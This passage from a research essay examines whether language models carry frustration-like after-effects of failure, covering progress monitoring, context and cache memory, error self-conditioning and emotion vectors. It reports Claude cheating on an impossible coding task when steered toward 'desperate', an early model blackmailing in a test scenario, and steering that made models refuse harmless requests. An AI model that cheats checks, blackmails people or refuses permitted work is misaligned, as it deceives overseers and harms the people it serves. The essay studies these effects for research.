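A growing shortfall could explain a reaction that grows over repeated failures, like the "desperate" pattern that Anthropic observed in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the time limit in that task applied to the code, not Claude's work on it, so Claude would have had to set its own deadline for this explanation to hold.

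### Slow progress toward certain success

To separate the theory from reward prediction error, suppose that the user will wait as long as necessary but would still like 2.5 tests per step. Every test has a known fix, so success is certain, and finishing earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, the value is 1 at every step, and the temporal-difference (TD) error is

δ = [0 + 1] − 1 = 0

whether the agent fixes four tests or one. At the last step the error is [1 + 0] − 1, which is also 0. The rate loop, by contrast, has an error of −1.5 at every slow step.

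With discounting, the slowdown produces a TD error at only one step, while the rate shortfall lasts for all 20 slow steps. If γ is 0.99, the value before the sixth step is 0.99⁴, or 0.961, because the agent expects to finish in five more steps. After that step it expects to need 19 more, so the value falls to 0.99¹⁸, or 0.835. The TD error is 0.99 × 0.835 − 0.961, or about −0.13. At the next step the value already reflects the slow pace, so the error is 0 again.

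The TD error can also be negative while the agent is progressing faster than its reference rate. If the agent is fixing four tests per step, 1.5 above the reference, and learns that the project may be canceled, its value estimate might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, a TD error of −0.6.

The two theories are hard to tell apart if the reference rate is the rate the agent expects. An agent that expects to pass one test per step would then have no shortfall at that pace. A good experiment therefore needs a reference rate that differs from the expected one, such as a pace the user requested.

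### Coasting in people

*Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) tested the theory's predictions about effort. The 24 participants, half of whom had bipolar disorder in remission, chose three goals, such as spending two hours a day on a work project. Three times a day for 21 days, they rated their effort, their progress and the progress they expected by the next report, each from 0 to 4.

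Later effort rose by 0.25 points for each point that progress was below expectation, and fell by 0.34 points for each point that it was above. People without bipolar disorder eased off more after better-than-expected progress (0.50 points) than people with it (0.19 points). Fulford and colleagues had predicted this difference because they suspected that mania can develop when people don't ease off after success.

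The results depend on self-reports from a small group. Fulford and colleagues also measured the change in effort against the period in which the progress occurred. Someone who works unusually hard one morning will probably make more progress than expected, then return to normal effort in the afternoon. This would look like coasting even if the person had no rate loop. The study also used expected progress as the standard, so it could not separate a rate loop from a prediction error. Fulford and colleagues note the resemblance to dopamine neurons.

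Experiments provide better evidence. In *On the mechanics of goal striving*, Thürmer, Scheier and Carver found that when people made better progress than they needed toward one goal, they then performed worse on it and better on an alternative goal. The second of their two experiments supported the idea that affect helped cause both changes.

#### Objections

Success encourages people, which seems to conflict with coasting. Carver replies that people have many goals, so when one is going well, they can turn to another. Daily reports from college students fit this reply. Seo and Patall, writing for the professional psychology society SPSP, report that students who felt good about their academic progress tended to study less the next day, and that pride in particular led to coasting.

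*Building momentum* offers a competing account of persistence with long-term goals:

goal momentum = progress accrued × current rate

Just before the slowdown, the coding agent has fixed 20 tests and is fixing 4 per step, so its momentum is 20 × 4, or 80. One step later, it has fixed 21 tests and is fixing 1 per step, so its momentum is 21. The momentum account therefore predicts that the agent will be less likely to persist after it slows down, whereas Carver and Scheier's theory predicts more effort. The predictions also differ when the agent is ahead on one of two tasks. Momentum should make it more likely to stay with that task, whereas coasting should make it more likely to switch to the other.

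When people fall behind, many give up instead of trying harder. Carver and Scheier explain this by adding an expectancy to the theory. People who run into difficulty assess their chances and withdraw if those seem poor. This addition makes the theory more realistic but less independent of frustration theory, because a rate loop alone can't explain giving up.

The reference rate is also hard to measure. If researchers infer it from how people feel, the theory can fit any result. *Examining how different social account timings influence stress resolution* reports a study of people's stress after a broken promise at work. Participants rated whether an explanation had come too early, too late or on time, and this measure of speed had no significant effect on how well their stress resolved. The researchers collected the ratings after varying the timing, which may have influenced the ratings. They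 suggest measuring people's preferred rate beforehand.

### What an agent would need

To run a rate loop, an agent would need a measure of its distance from the goal, a record of its earlier distance, a reference rate of progress, and a response when its progress is slower than that rate.

#### Distance and position

When a test report lists 20 failures, a coding agent can use that count as its distance from the goal. Many tasks, such as finding a proof, have no such count, so the model would have to estimate the distance itself. The internal estimates that researchers have found are the value axis, which falls before Qwen backtracks, and the confidence that agents state at each step. Both concern the chance of success rather than the distance to the goal. If success were certain throughout a task, an accurate estimate of that chance would stay the same as the agent got closer to finishing.

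Some activations carry information about how far a model has got in its reasoning. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Liu and Wang, who trained a small network to estimate reasoning progress from a model's activations and predict the best point to stop. But being further through the text does not necessarily mean being closer to the answer. A model halfway through its reasoning may have spent all of it on an approach that fails.

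A probe could also detect position in the text from the kind of work the model is doing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, had GPT-5 sort 410,991 sentences from 15 models' solutions into eight activities. Reasoning models mostly read and analyzed the problem at the start, calculated in the middle, and did more checking toward the end. A probe that recognized checking would therefore indicate a late position, even if the solution was getting no closer to the answer. To separate position from distance to the answer, researchers could insert a long calculation that contributes nothing, which would advance the position without changing the distance.

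*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies directions in the activations that make reasoning shorter or longer. Steering toward slower thinking raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. This shows that steering can control how long a model reasons, but not that the model measures its rate of progress toward an answer.

#### The record and the reference rate

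The record is the easiest requirement to meet, because earlier test reports usually remain in the context. A model that reads "20 failed" and then "19 failed" has the information to calculate a rate of one fewer failure per report, but it may not do so without being asked.

The closest evidence for a reference rate comes from training models to respect a budget. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to give correct answers within a length stated in the prompt. A budget and a distance to the goal together imply a required rate. For example, an agent with 16 steps to pass 40 tests must average 2.5 tests per step. But a model can keep to a budget by tracking only how much it has written and cutting its work short, without monitoring its rate of progress.

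No study appears to have tested whether a language model compares its rate of progress with a reference rate.

#### Responses to slow progress

Models sometimes comment on how their work is going. One of the eight activities in the study by Li and colleagues was monitoring, which covers expressions of uncertainty and remarks about progress, with typical words such as "confusing" and "messy". It made up 0.9 to 2.1 percent of the tokens from open reasoning models and was most common near the beginning and end. In correct solutions, exploration more often led to monitoring or a new analysis of the problem, while in incorrect ones the model more often kept calculating or stopped too early. Monitoring may therefore help, though easier problems could also produce this pattern. These remarks also don't show that a model tracks its rate of progress, since it can call its algebra messy without estimating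 how fast it is advancing.

An agent can detect that it is stuck without a full rate loop. It only has to detect that the distance from its goal has stopped shrinking, which amounts to a reference rate of zero. Even so, the small models in Gumaan's experiments became more likely to repeat a tool call after it had failed. Web research agents, by contrast, often announced a different approach. This might have been because their progress was too slow, because a search had returned nothing, or because people who write about research often change course. Varying the rate of progress while keeping the latest result the same would help distinguish these explanations.

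Reasoning models show little sign of coasting. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) found that, on questions such as "7+2", reasoning models spent 5 to 20 times longer than models answering directly, with little or no gain in accuracy. Yue and colleagues describe models that continue to reason after producing the correct answer. These findings count only weakly against a rate loop, because coasting is useful when another goal needs the effort, and a model answering a single question has no other goal.

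### Monitors in the surrounding software

Developers have built progress monitors into the software that runs a model. A harness may count steps and end the run at a limit, or keep a to-do list that the model updates. *The Evolution of Thought* (2025) uses a set of rules to detect the point at which a model's reasoning is complete. The survey by Yue and colleagues describes several other methods:

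| Method | What it measures | Standard | What happens next | Where the comparison takes place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based stopping | Information gained at each step | A preset threshold | Reasoning stops after several steps below the threshold | Software |
| DEER | The model's confidence in a trial answer | A preset threshold | The model answers, or returns to its reasoning | Software |
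| Correctness probe | The predicted chance that the current answer is right | A preset threshold | The model answers, or continues | Software |
| S-GRPO | Nothing explicit | None stated | The model decides when to stop | Model, if anywhere |

Entropy-based stopping is the most similar to Carver and Scheier's rate loop, because it compares a rate with a standard and acts on the result. But the developers choose the standard, and the only response is to stop, whereas a person who falls behind usually tries harder first. DEER and the correctness probe compare a level of confidence, rather than a rate, with a threshold.

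S-GRPO is a training method that gives a correct answer more reward the earlier the model stops reasoning. After training, the model needs no outside monitor to determine when to stop. It might have learned to track its progress, or only to recognize text in which a correct answer has already appeared.

An agent made up of a model and a harness could meet all four requirements even if the model met none of them. Suppose the harness adds the message "You fixed 1 test; the target is 2.5" and the model then changes its approach. The harness made the comparison, and the model may have responded to the message as it would to any instruction. If the response disappears when the harness stops sending the message, the experiment gives no evidence that the model has a monitor.

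### A test for a reference rate

Researchers could look for a rate loop in the model by varying the actual and requested rates of progress independently. In every condition, the agent would have 20 failing tests left, a guarantee that each has a working fix, and no deadline. The researchers would write the record of earlier steps themselves, without stating the agent's rate. They would also give the agent a second task so that it could shift its effort.

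| Tests fixed per step | Tests requested per step | Rate loop | Signal of rate alone | Undiscounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

As in the test for prediction errors, they could then fit

activation = a × rate − b × requested rate

and check that a and b are both positive and about equal. The theory also predicts that the agent will turn to the second task most readily when it is fixing three tests per step and the user has asked for one.

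A further condition would present the same requested rate as another team's target on a different project. The agent would then have no reason to adopt that rate as its standard, so a rate loop would no longer respond as before, but a signal that merely reflected the number in the prompt would.

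## The context window and external memory as carriers of after-effects

An after-effect needs something to carry it from the failure to the later behavior. In a rat, physical changes in the body and brain do this. A language model with fixed weights can carry the effect of a failure forward only in text, stored activations or files.

### The deletion argument

The probabilities that a model gives to the next token depend on two things:

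next-token probabilities = f(weights, context)

If the coding agent fails ten times and the user then opens a new session with the original request and files, the weights and context are the same as before the first attempt, so the token probabilities are too. Random sampling may produce a different program, but the ten failures don't influence which one.

The software also keeps some activations between tokens, and these might seem to be a separate memory. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. Later tokens use the key to determine how much weight to give the earlier token, and the value is the information they take from it. For the token at position p,

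key = R(p) h W₁

value = h W₂

where h is the token's normalized activation, W₁ and W₂ are fixed weights, and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on position. The software stores keys and values in a cache so that it does not have to compute them again.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested whether this cache holds any information that the text does not. They removed it from six small models (up to 4 billion parameters) and had the models recompute everything for each new token. When the software always chose the most probable token, all six models wrote the same 30 tokens as they had with the cache, so the cache saves time but adds no information.

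Discarding part of the cache without recomputing it changes the output. With five memory-saving methods that do this, only 5 to 28 percent of tokens matched those generated with the full cache. The text of a failure therefore affects the model only through the activations computed from it.

Deletion also has to be complete to remove an after-effect. If the software drops the cached activations for a failed test but keeps those for the tokens after it, the failure can still have an effect, because the model computed the later activations with the failure in context. The agent's later messages may refer to the failure, and the code it changed may still be on disk. The user may also remember the failure and word the next request differently.

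| Carrier | What it keeps | When the trace ends |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | The words of the attempt and the feedback | The harness removes it |
| Cached activations | Results computed from that text | The software discards them |
| Notes and files | Whatever the agent or harness wrote down | Someone deletes them, or the harness stops loading them |
| An animal's stress hormones | A general bodily state | Minutes to hours later |
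| An animal's synapses | Learned associations | Days to years later |

The traces an event leaves in an animal keep acting even if the event is never presented again. A stressed rat has a raised level of corticosterone, a hormone that affects many kinds of behavior at once, whether or not anything reminds it of the empty food box. The trace can even outlast the memory, as when some people with severe amnesia stay sad after a sad film they can no longer remember. A model with fixed weights has no equivalent unless a developer builds one into the software around it.

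### Emotion vectors in Claude

The deletion argument shows where a trace must be, but not how the model uses it. The most detailed evidence of that use comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found the "desperate" direction. The researchers derived each of the study's 171 directions, or emotion vectors, from 1,200 stories, 12 on each of 100 topics. They used activations only from the 50th token of each story onward, when the emotion should be apparent. They also removed the main directions that together explained half the variation in emotionally neutral transcripts, so that the vectors would depend less on unrelated features of the text.

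To check that the emotion vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary, researchers gave Claude user messages that differed only in how much Tylenol, a painkiller, the user had taken. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Emotional vocabulary could not explain this result, because only a number had changed.

The vectors also influence choices. Claude chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while Claude read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either activity in a pair, it would choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time with "blissful"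 and 15 percent with "hostile".

#### Local activity and earlier context

The researchers found no evidence of the persistent activity that should appear if a failure put Claude into a lasting emotional state. The emotion vectors are local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the current passage or to what Claude is about to write. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. In a test that gave Claude material for blackmail, the "desperate" vector was active while Claude read an executive's desperate emails and again while it considered its own position, then returned to normal when Claude went back to routine email.

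Earlier events still affect these local representations. In one experiment, a user wrote that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words. In the early layers, the activations for the party description were nearly the same in both versions. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stayed somewhat more active after the good news, and the difference became large at the colon before Claude's reply. Across eight other prompts, activity at that colon correlated with activity during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message.

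Anthropic proposes that the model uses attention to keep track of emotions. When an earlier event becomes relevant, the model can retrieve the event's representation from the earlier tokens, so it does not need to keep the emotion active in between. A person might similarly reread an old letter and become angry again. The comparison is imperfect because the person's anger would persist for a while after they put the letter away.

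This account fits what happened in the impossible coding task. The "desperate" vector became less active once the tests passed, even though all the reports of failure were still in the context, so its activity did not simply track the number of failures in the text. The account also predicts that if the agent paused between two failures to write something routine, such as a list of file names, the vector's activity should fall and then rise again, whereas a hormone-like state would stay high throughout. The researchers do not report testing this prediction.

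Failing to find a persistent state is weaker evidence than finding one would be, because the vectors come from passages that express an emotion. They are well suited to detecting emotion in the current passage but could miss a background state that is represented differently. Vectors built from dialogues gave similar results.

#### What steering adds

Steering with the "desperate" vector shows what would happen if the activity did persist. It has a large effect on cheating, so activity of this kind can change how an agent responds to failure. In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) describes the result as a 14-fold increase from amplifying desperation. That figure compares the cheating rate with the vector fully added (70 percent) to the rate with it fully subtracted (5 percent), so the increase over Claude's unsteered behavior must be smaller if subtraction reduced cheating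 at all.

Steering toward "calm" reduced cheating, and steering away from "calm" increased it. When steered away from "calm", Claude wrote outbursts in capital letters and celebrated when its cheat worked, but when it was steered toward "desperate", its reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical. Anthropic found a similar pattern in the blackmail scenarios with an early version of the model. The model committed blackmail 22 percent of the time without steering, more often when steered toward "desperate", and less often when steered toward "calm".

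### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word had a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

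The models were less accurate when the history contained more errors. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. These models were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, so the length of the context was not the problem. The task has to be hard enough for errors to occur. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models kept a written counter accurate when it only had to rise by 1 each turn.

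Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that 90 percent of the calculations in the training text come from careful writers, who make errors 1 percent of the time, and 10 percent come from careless writers, who make errors 30 percent of the time. A good predictor works out which kind of writer it is reading:

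| Last ten answers | Probability that the writer is careless | Predicted error rate for the next answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 right | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 13% | 4.7% |
| 7 right, 3 wrong | 99.6% | 30% |

A model that writes what it predicts would then make more errors after its own errors. Nothing in this process evaluates the errors as bad. Sinha's group also gave the models no feedback about whether their answers were right, so the experiment contained no disappointing outcome. Self-conditioning is an after-effect of errors, but it doesn't require the model to expect a reward or to compare an outcome with that expectation.

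*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect for whole answers. For each of a set of difficult science questions, the researchers put a wrong answer in the context as if the model had given it. Each question had four options, so about a third of a model's wrong answers would match the planted one by chance. In seven small models, the share that matched was 65 to 94 percent after five repetitions of the planted answer and 75 to 99 percent after ten. The researchers picked the wrong answers at random, so these were not errors the models were already prone to.

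Correct answers had a similar effect. After being shown a correct program five times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only one distinct program in 50 attempts on three of five problems, compared with 13, 3 and 27 without the example. This is further evidence that repetition causes the effect and that failure contributes little.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the share of errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha's group suggests that reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may have worked out each step afresh because the harness removed their earlier reasoning. The group saw no references to earlier answers in the reasoning it inspected, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

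Deleting old turns also helped models that did not use thinking mode. Gemma 3 12B performed better the fewer recent turns the harness kept. Deletion worked because the latest turn contained the running total, so the model lost nothing it needed. Asking models to check their earlier work was less reliable because they sometimes made new errors while checking.

To see whether the effect matters outside this task, the same researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning was involved in 20 percent of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33 percent on WebShop (a simulated store) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks). These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for descriptions of agents repeating mistakes and did not test whether the agents recovered when the mistakes were removed.

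Self-conditioning could also contribute to Gemma's rising distress over repeated rejections, because each complaint stays in the context and makes another more likely.

### What summaries and notes preserve

An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window. The harness can then prompt the model for a summary of the work so far and start a new context from it. The original text and its cached activations are gone, so a failure affects later work only if the summary mentions it or its effects.

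A summary can keep useful information while removing text that the model might imitate. For example, Qwen copied its earlier programs less often after Kwon and colleagues replaced them with a written summary. Such a summary records which approach failed without keeping ten examples of it in the context window.

Reflexion uses verbal criticism in place of numerical rewards and carries it from one attempt to the next. After a failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next, and the harness adds the note to the context of the next attempt. The model might write "The function fails on empty lists" or "I keep making careless mistakes." Both notes record the same failure, but the second gives the agent little to act on. If models continue text in the most likely way, the second note might even make careless mistakes more likely.

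A note's usefulness also depends on how accurate its diagnosis is. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the youngest author from a set of answers and later explained their mistakes. One especially self-critical model used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, often about its own reasoning. The bias also affected this model's judgments the most. Each session started with an empty context, so these explanations could not affect the next one. The study did not test whether the model would judge better with its explanation still in the context.

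Developers can also carry an after-effect as a number. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent with a separate emotional state, made up of valence, arousal and dominance, that changes gradually. A simplified version for valence alone would be

new valence = λ × old valence + (1 − λ) × valence of the latest event

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the inertia. With λ = 0.8, an event of −1 moves a neutral agent to −0.2, and after five neutral events the valence is still −0.07. In the actual system, agents with moderate inertia recovered gradually from a disturbance, while those with too much inertia became stuck in one emotional state.

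Such a number would remain even if every word about the failure were deleted, and in that way it resembles a hormone. But it is part of the software, so it would give the agent as a whole a lingering state without showing that language models develop one on their own.

### Whether a record can be a lingering state

A skeptic could accept all of this and still say that a record of failure is only information. A programmer who reads in a colleague's notes that ten fixes have failed will try something else without being frustrated. If a language model merely reads about its past in the same way, "after-effect" is a misleading name for ordinary use of evidence.

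One way to test this objection is to ask whether the record changes behavior more than its information justifies. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then answer again. In the second round, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received either no advice or advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy.

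Without any advice, Gemma's confidence in its first guess about a city's latitude was 21 percentage points too high when it could see the guess and almost exactly right when the guess was hidden. Seeing the guess gave it no new information about the latitude. Averaged over all the advice conditions, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5 percent of the time when it could not.

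The effect depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it about equally often whether it was visible (33.2 percent) or hidden (31.3 percent). On an easy task, Gemma usually corrected the error when the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one, so it was not just copying the answer it saw.

Gemma also reacted too strongly to contradiction. Suppose that a model is 75 percent confident and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

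(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it changed its confidence after disagreement by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. A change that large would lower the confidence in this example to about 0.27. Its changes after agreement were close to the correct size. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential.

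These results are evidence against the claim that models treat the record purely as information. But they do not show a lingering state, because replacing one letter with "xx" removed the effect of the earlier choice. They also concern commitment to an answer, and the model received no feedback that it had failed.

#### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) varied the source of an error while keeping its wording the same. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's thoughts, kept only the tasks on which the agent did not object, and then asked it to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the false step as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the agent's memory.

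Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected a false step that appeared only in its own thoughts. It explicitly rejected the step 60 percent of the time when it also appeared as a user's message, and 87 percent of the time when it appeared in memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label that placed the step outside the agent's thoughts significantly increased corrections. Repeating the step within the agent's own thoughts barely increased corrections for Qwen2.5-72B, so the label mattered more than the repetition.

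The agents often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false step, and the labels made little difference to their final answers. In another test, however, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen problems it had already solved. Qwen's final answer adopted a false step about 83 percent of the time when the step came from Qwen's own thoughts and at most 3.3 percent of the time when the step came from outside.

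In the *Pigeonholing* experiments, a model's own text influenced it less than the user's text on coding problems but more on controversial questions. Wrong answers lowered coding accuracy by 36 percent when they appeared as the model's own and by 45 percent when they came from the user. On controversial questions, models reversed their position 28 percent of the time after seeing the opposite view as their own earlier answer and 18 percent of the time after seeing it as the user's.

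#### Three versions of one history

No study here compares failure histories that differ only in whose failures they are. An experimenter could write one record of ten failed attempts and present it in three ways:

- as the model's own turns, with the test reports
- as the turns of another agent, with the same reports
- as a neutral summary stating that the model made ten attempts and that all of them failed

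The prompt should describe the other agent as an identical copy of the model. Otherwise the other agent's failures would be weaker evidence of the model's own chances, and a purely rational reader would respond to them less. Afterward, the model would work on a task to which the failures are irrelevant. The experimenter would measure how long it persists and how often it cheats, and compare the results with those of a model that had read an equally long record without failures.

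| What changes behavior on the new task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None of the three | The model uses the failures as information about the old task |
| All three | The model responds to failure as a topic, whoever failed |
| Both full records, but not the summary | The model imitates the text of the attempts |
| Its own record and the summary, but not the other agent's record | The model responds to its own failure, even without the original wording |
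| Only its own record | The effect depends on the model's own turns, through their wording or their role label |

The pattern in the fourth row would be the best evidence for something like frustration, because neither imitation nor general information about failure explains it. Varying how much success came before the failures would make the experiment a test for contrast effects.

The experimenter would also have to check that the model distinguishes the other agent's failures from its own. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents misleading advice from users and found that they often presented it as their own idea, with phrases such as "I think". Such claims more than doubled when the prompt contained such advice. A model might similarly write about the other agent's failures as its own.

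#### Restoring the activations without the text

Even the fourth pattern would not show whether the model had a state or only a tendency to respond to sentences about itself. To separate the two, researchers can hold the text constant and change the activations. Glover's study with Gemma 3 1B comes closest to doing this. Glover recorded the model's activations while it read about an experience, kept the features that distinguished this experience from others, and later added them back as an "echo". The model then chose between a blue path, where earlier travelers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had been safe.

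| What the model received | Choices of the safe path |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the past | 20% |
| Echo only | 22% |
| Written description | 52% |
| Written description and echo | 80% |

The echo had no effect by itself but increased the effect of the written record. If this holds up, a stored activation can carry something that a short description leaves out. The evidence is weak, though, because each figure comes from 40 choices and, at the strength used, about half of the model's responses turned into unrelated stories. The gain also came from trials that named the blue path first, in which the safe choice rose from 10 to 70 percent. With the red path first, the figures imply that the description alone already led to the safe choice about 95 percent of the time.

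Glover's four conditions did not include a random direction of the same size, which might also have helped the model overcome its preference for the first option. In a similar experiment on failure, researchers could record activations at the end of ten failed attempts and add them to a run whose context contains only the neutral summary. If the agent then cheated more or gave up sooner than it did with a random direction, the activations would carry an after-effect missing from the summary.

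## Whether training instils anticipatory responses to failure

Failures during training can change a language model's weights, and those changes remain after the record of the failures is deleted. Deleting the record removes a failure's influence only if the weights were fixed when it happened. Training could therefore give a model a lasting reaction to situations in which it used to fail, much as a rat can learn to hesitate in a runway where it has often found no food.

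### Anticipatory frustration

In Amsel's theory, primary frustration occurs when an animal discovers that an expected reward is missing. Anticipatory frustration is a learned response to the cues that come before that discovery. Suppose a rat has often found food in a box at the end of a black runway, and the experimenter then starts leaving the box empty on half of the trials. Each empty box frustrates the rat just after it has run past the black walls. After enough trials, the walls evoke a weaker form of the frustration while the rat is still running. This anticipatory frustration conflicts with the rat's expectation of food, so the rat slows down or hesitates. If it keeps going and sometimes finds food, it gradually learns to run in spite of the response, which eventually becomes a signal to continue.

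This response occurs before the outcome and depends on the cue, so a white runway that has always led to food does not evoke it. It also requires a history of expected reward, because it derives from primary frustration.

The corresponding hypothesis for language models has four steps:

1. During training, an agent often fails in a certain kind of situation, such as projects that use a particular test library.
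2. The updates change the weights so that this situation evokes an internal response associated with failure.
3. After release, the agent meets a similar situation. No reward signal reaches it, but the response occurs as soon as it reads the name of the library.
4. The response changes what the agent does. It might check its work more often, hedge or give up.

The second step does not follow automatically from the way reinforcement learning updates a model. Take the earlier example of a model that gives the right answer a quarter of the time, and suppose that after a certain cue every attempt has an advantage of −0.5, whatever the answer. A right answer then lowers its own score by 0.5 × 0.75, and a wrong answer raises the right answer's score by 0.5 × 0.25. The average change is

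0.25 × (−0.375) + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0

If a cue precedes failure regardless of what the model does, the training update has no effect on its choices on average. When the cue is in the prompt, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) also removes the negative advantage, because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt. A rat can learn to associate a cue with an empty box even if its actions make no difference, but this kind of training favors representing that a cue predicts failure only if doing so helps the model choose better actions.

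### The emoji maze

Even when a model has such a reason, it could learn to avoid the bad action without developing any broader reaction to it. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) tested whether rewards have broader effects when the situation has no emotional meaning. They trained several language models, mainly Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a maze of emoji, choosing one of four directions at each step. A ruler tile ("Gold") brought a positive reward, a card index ("Mold") a negative one, and a receipt ("Path") a nearly neutral one. The researchers chose emoji with similar emotional associations.

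A replication by the Hugging Face user davidafrica, in *functional-wellbeing*, gives the rewards as +20 for Gold, −10 for Mold and −0.1 for each step on Path. Both projects used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.

After training, Han's group averaged the model's activations for the choices that led to each type of tile and calculated two directions:

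v_Gold = a_Gold − ½(a_Mold + a_Path)

v_Mold = a_Mold − ½(a_Gold + a_Path)

Here a_Gold is the average for choices that led to Gold, and the other terms are defined the same way. The directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine similarity of about −0.85.

The formulas themselves produce some of this opposition. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5 even if the tiles had nothing to do with success or failure. Han's group also tried a stricter comparison, which measures both directions from Path alone. Equally spaced averages would then give a cosine of +0.5, but the directions still pointed opposite ways, so Path must lie roughly between Gold and Mold, as a neutral outcome should.

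The replication shows when this arrangement develops. These are its cosines in the late layers:

| Model | Training steps | Cosine of the two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 375 | −0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 400 | +0.09 |

The result for Qwen3-4B is hardly different from the −0.5 expected of unrelated categories, so it only weakly supports the original finding in the same model. The larger Qwen model's result supports the finding much more strongly. Llama never mastered the maze, and its directions did not become opposed. davidafrica suggests that the axis appears in models that master the task. If so, collecting low rewards is not enough to produce the axis, and the model also has to learn which moves are good, but the evidence for this comes from only a few training runs. In the early layers, the cosine is strongly negative in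 every model simply because Gold and Mold are different emoji, so those layers are uninformative.

### Effects outside the maze

Han and colleagues then tested the two directions on tasks that had nothing to do with mazes. The punishment direction, v_Mold, made words about failure and impossibility more probable and lined up with the activation patterns for negative emotions. Steering a model with it had four effects:

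- The model described itself more negatively.
- It expressed less confidence in its answers.
- It backtracked excessively while reasoning.
- It refused more requests, including harmless ones.

Steering with v_Gold had the reverse effects. The directions also tracked correctness on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with activations pointing more toward v_Gold for correct answers and more toward v_Mold for incorrect ones. This difference held among answers given with similar confidence, so it does not reflect confidence alone.

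The researchers call the line from v_Mold to v_Gold a functional welfare axis and interpret it as a measure of how far the model is succeeding or failing at what it is trying to do.

These effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji brought reward and which brought punishment, so the emoji themselves could not have caused them. The effects also remained across model families, model sizes and training algorithms, whether training adjusted all the weights or only a small set of added ones.

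The most informative control used models that had never been trained on the maze. Adding the directions from a trained model to an untrained model's activations produced the same four effects. In the untrained model, the directions also distinguished correct from incorrect answers, but not good maze moves from bad ones, because that model had no information about which emoji was which. Vectors calculated from the untrained model's own maze activations had little relation to emotion.

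Before maze training, the model therefore already had a direction for something like "this is going badly", and training connected maze moves to it. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for functional valence in language models, describes this as rotating the representation of maze trajectories onto an existing axis. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that the axis comes from learning to predict text.

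Conditioning in animals is similar. A rat can already feel frustration and learns only which runway to associate with it. If reward training in general works like training in the maze, a few neutral symbols could come to make a model doubtful, negative and inclined to refuse.

#### How closely the maze matches Amsel's theory

The directions come from choices that led to a tile, so they capture something present before the tile's reward, as an anticipatory response should be. They resemble an anticipatory response less closely in other ways.

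First, the effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples without rewards, replaced reinforcement learning. Knowing which moves are right seems enough to connect the maze to the axis. In Amsel's theory, by contrast, the response depends on having gone unrewarded.

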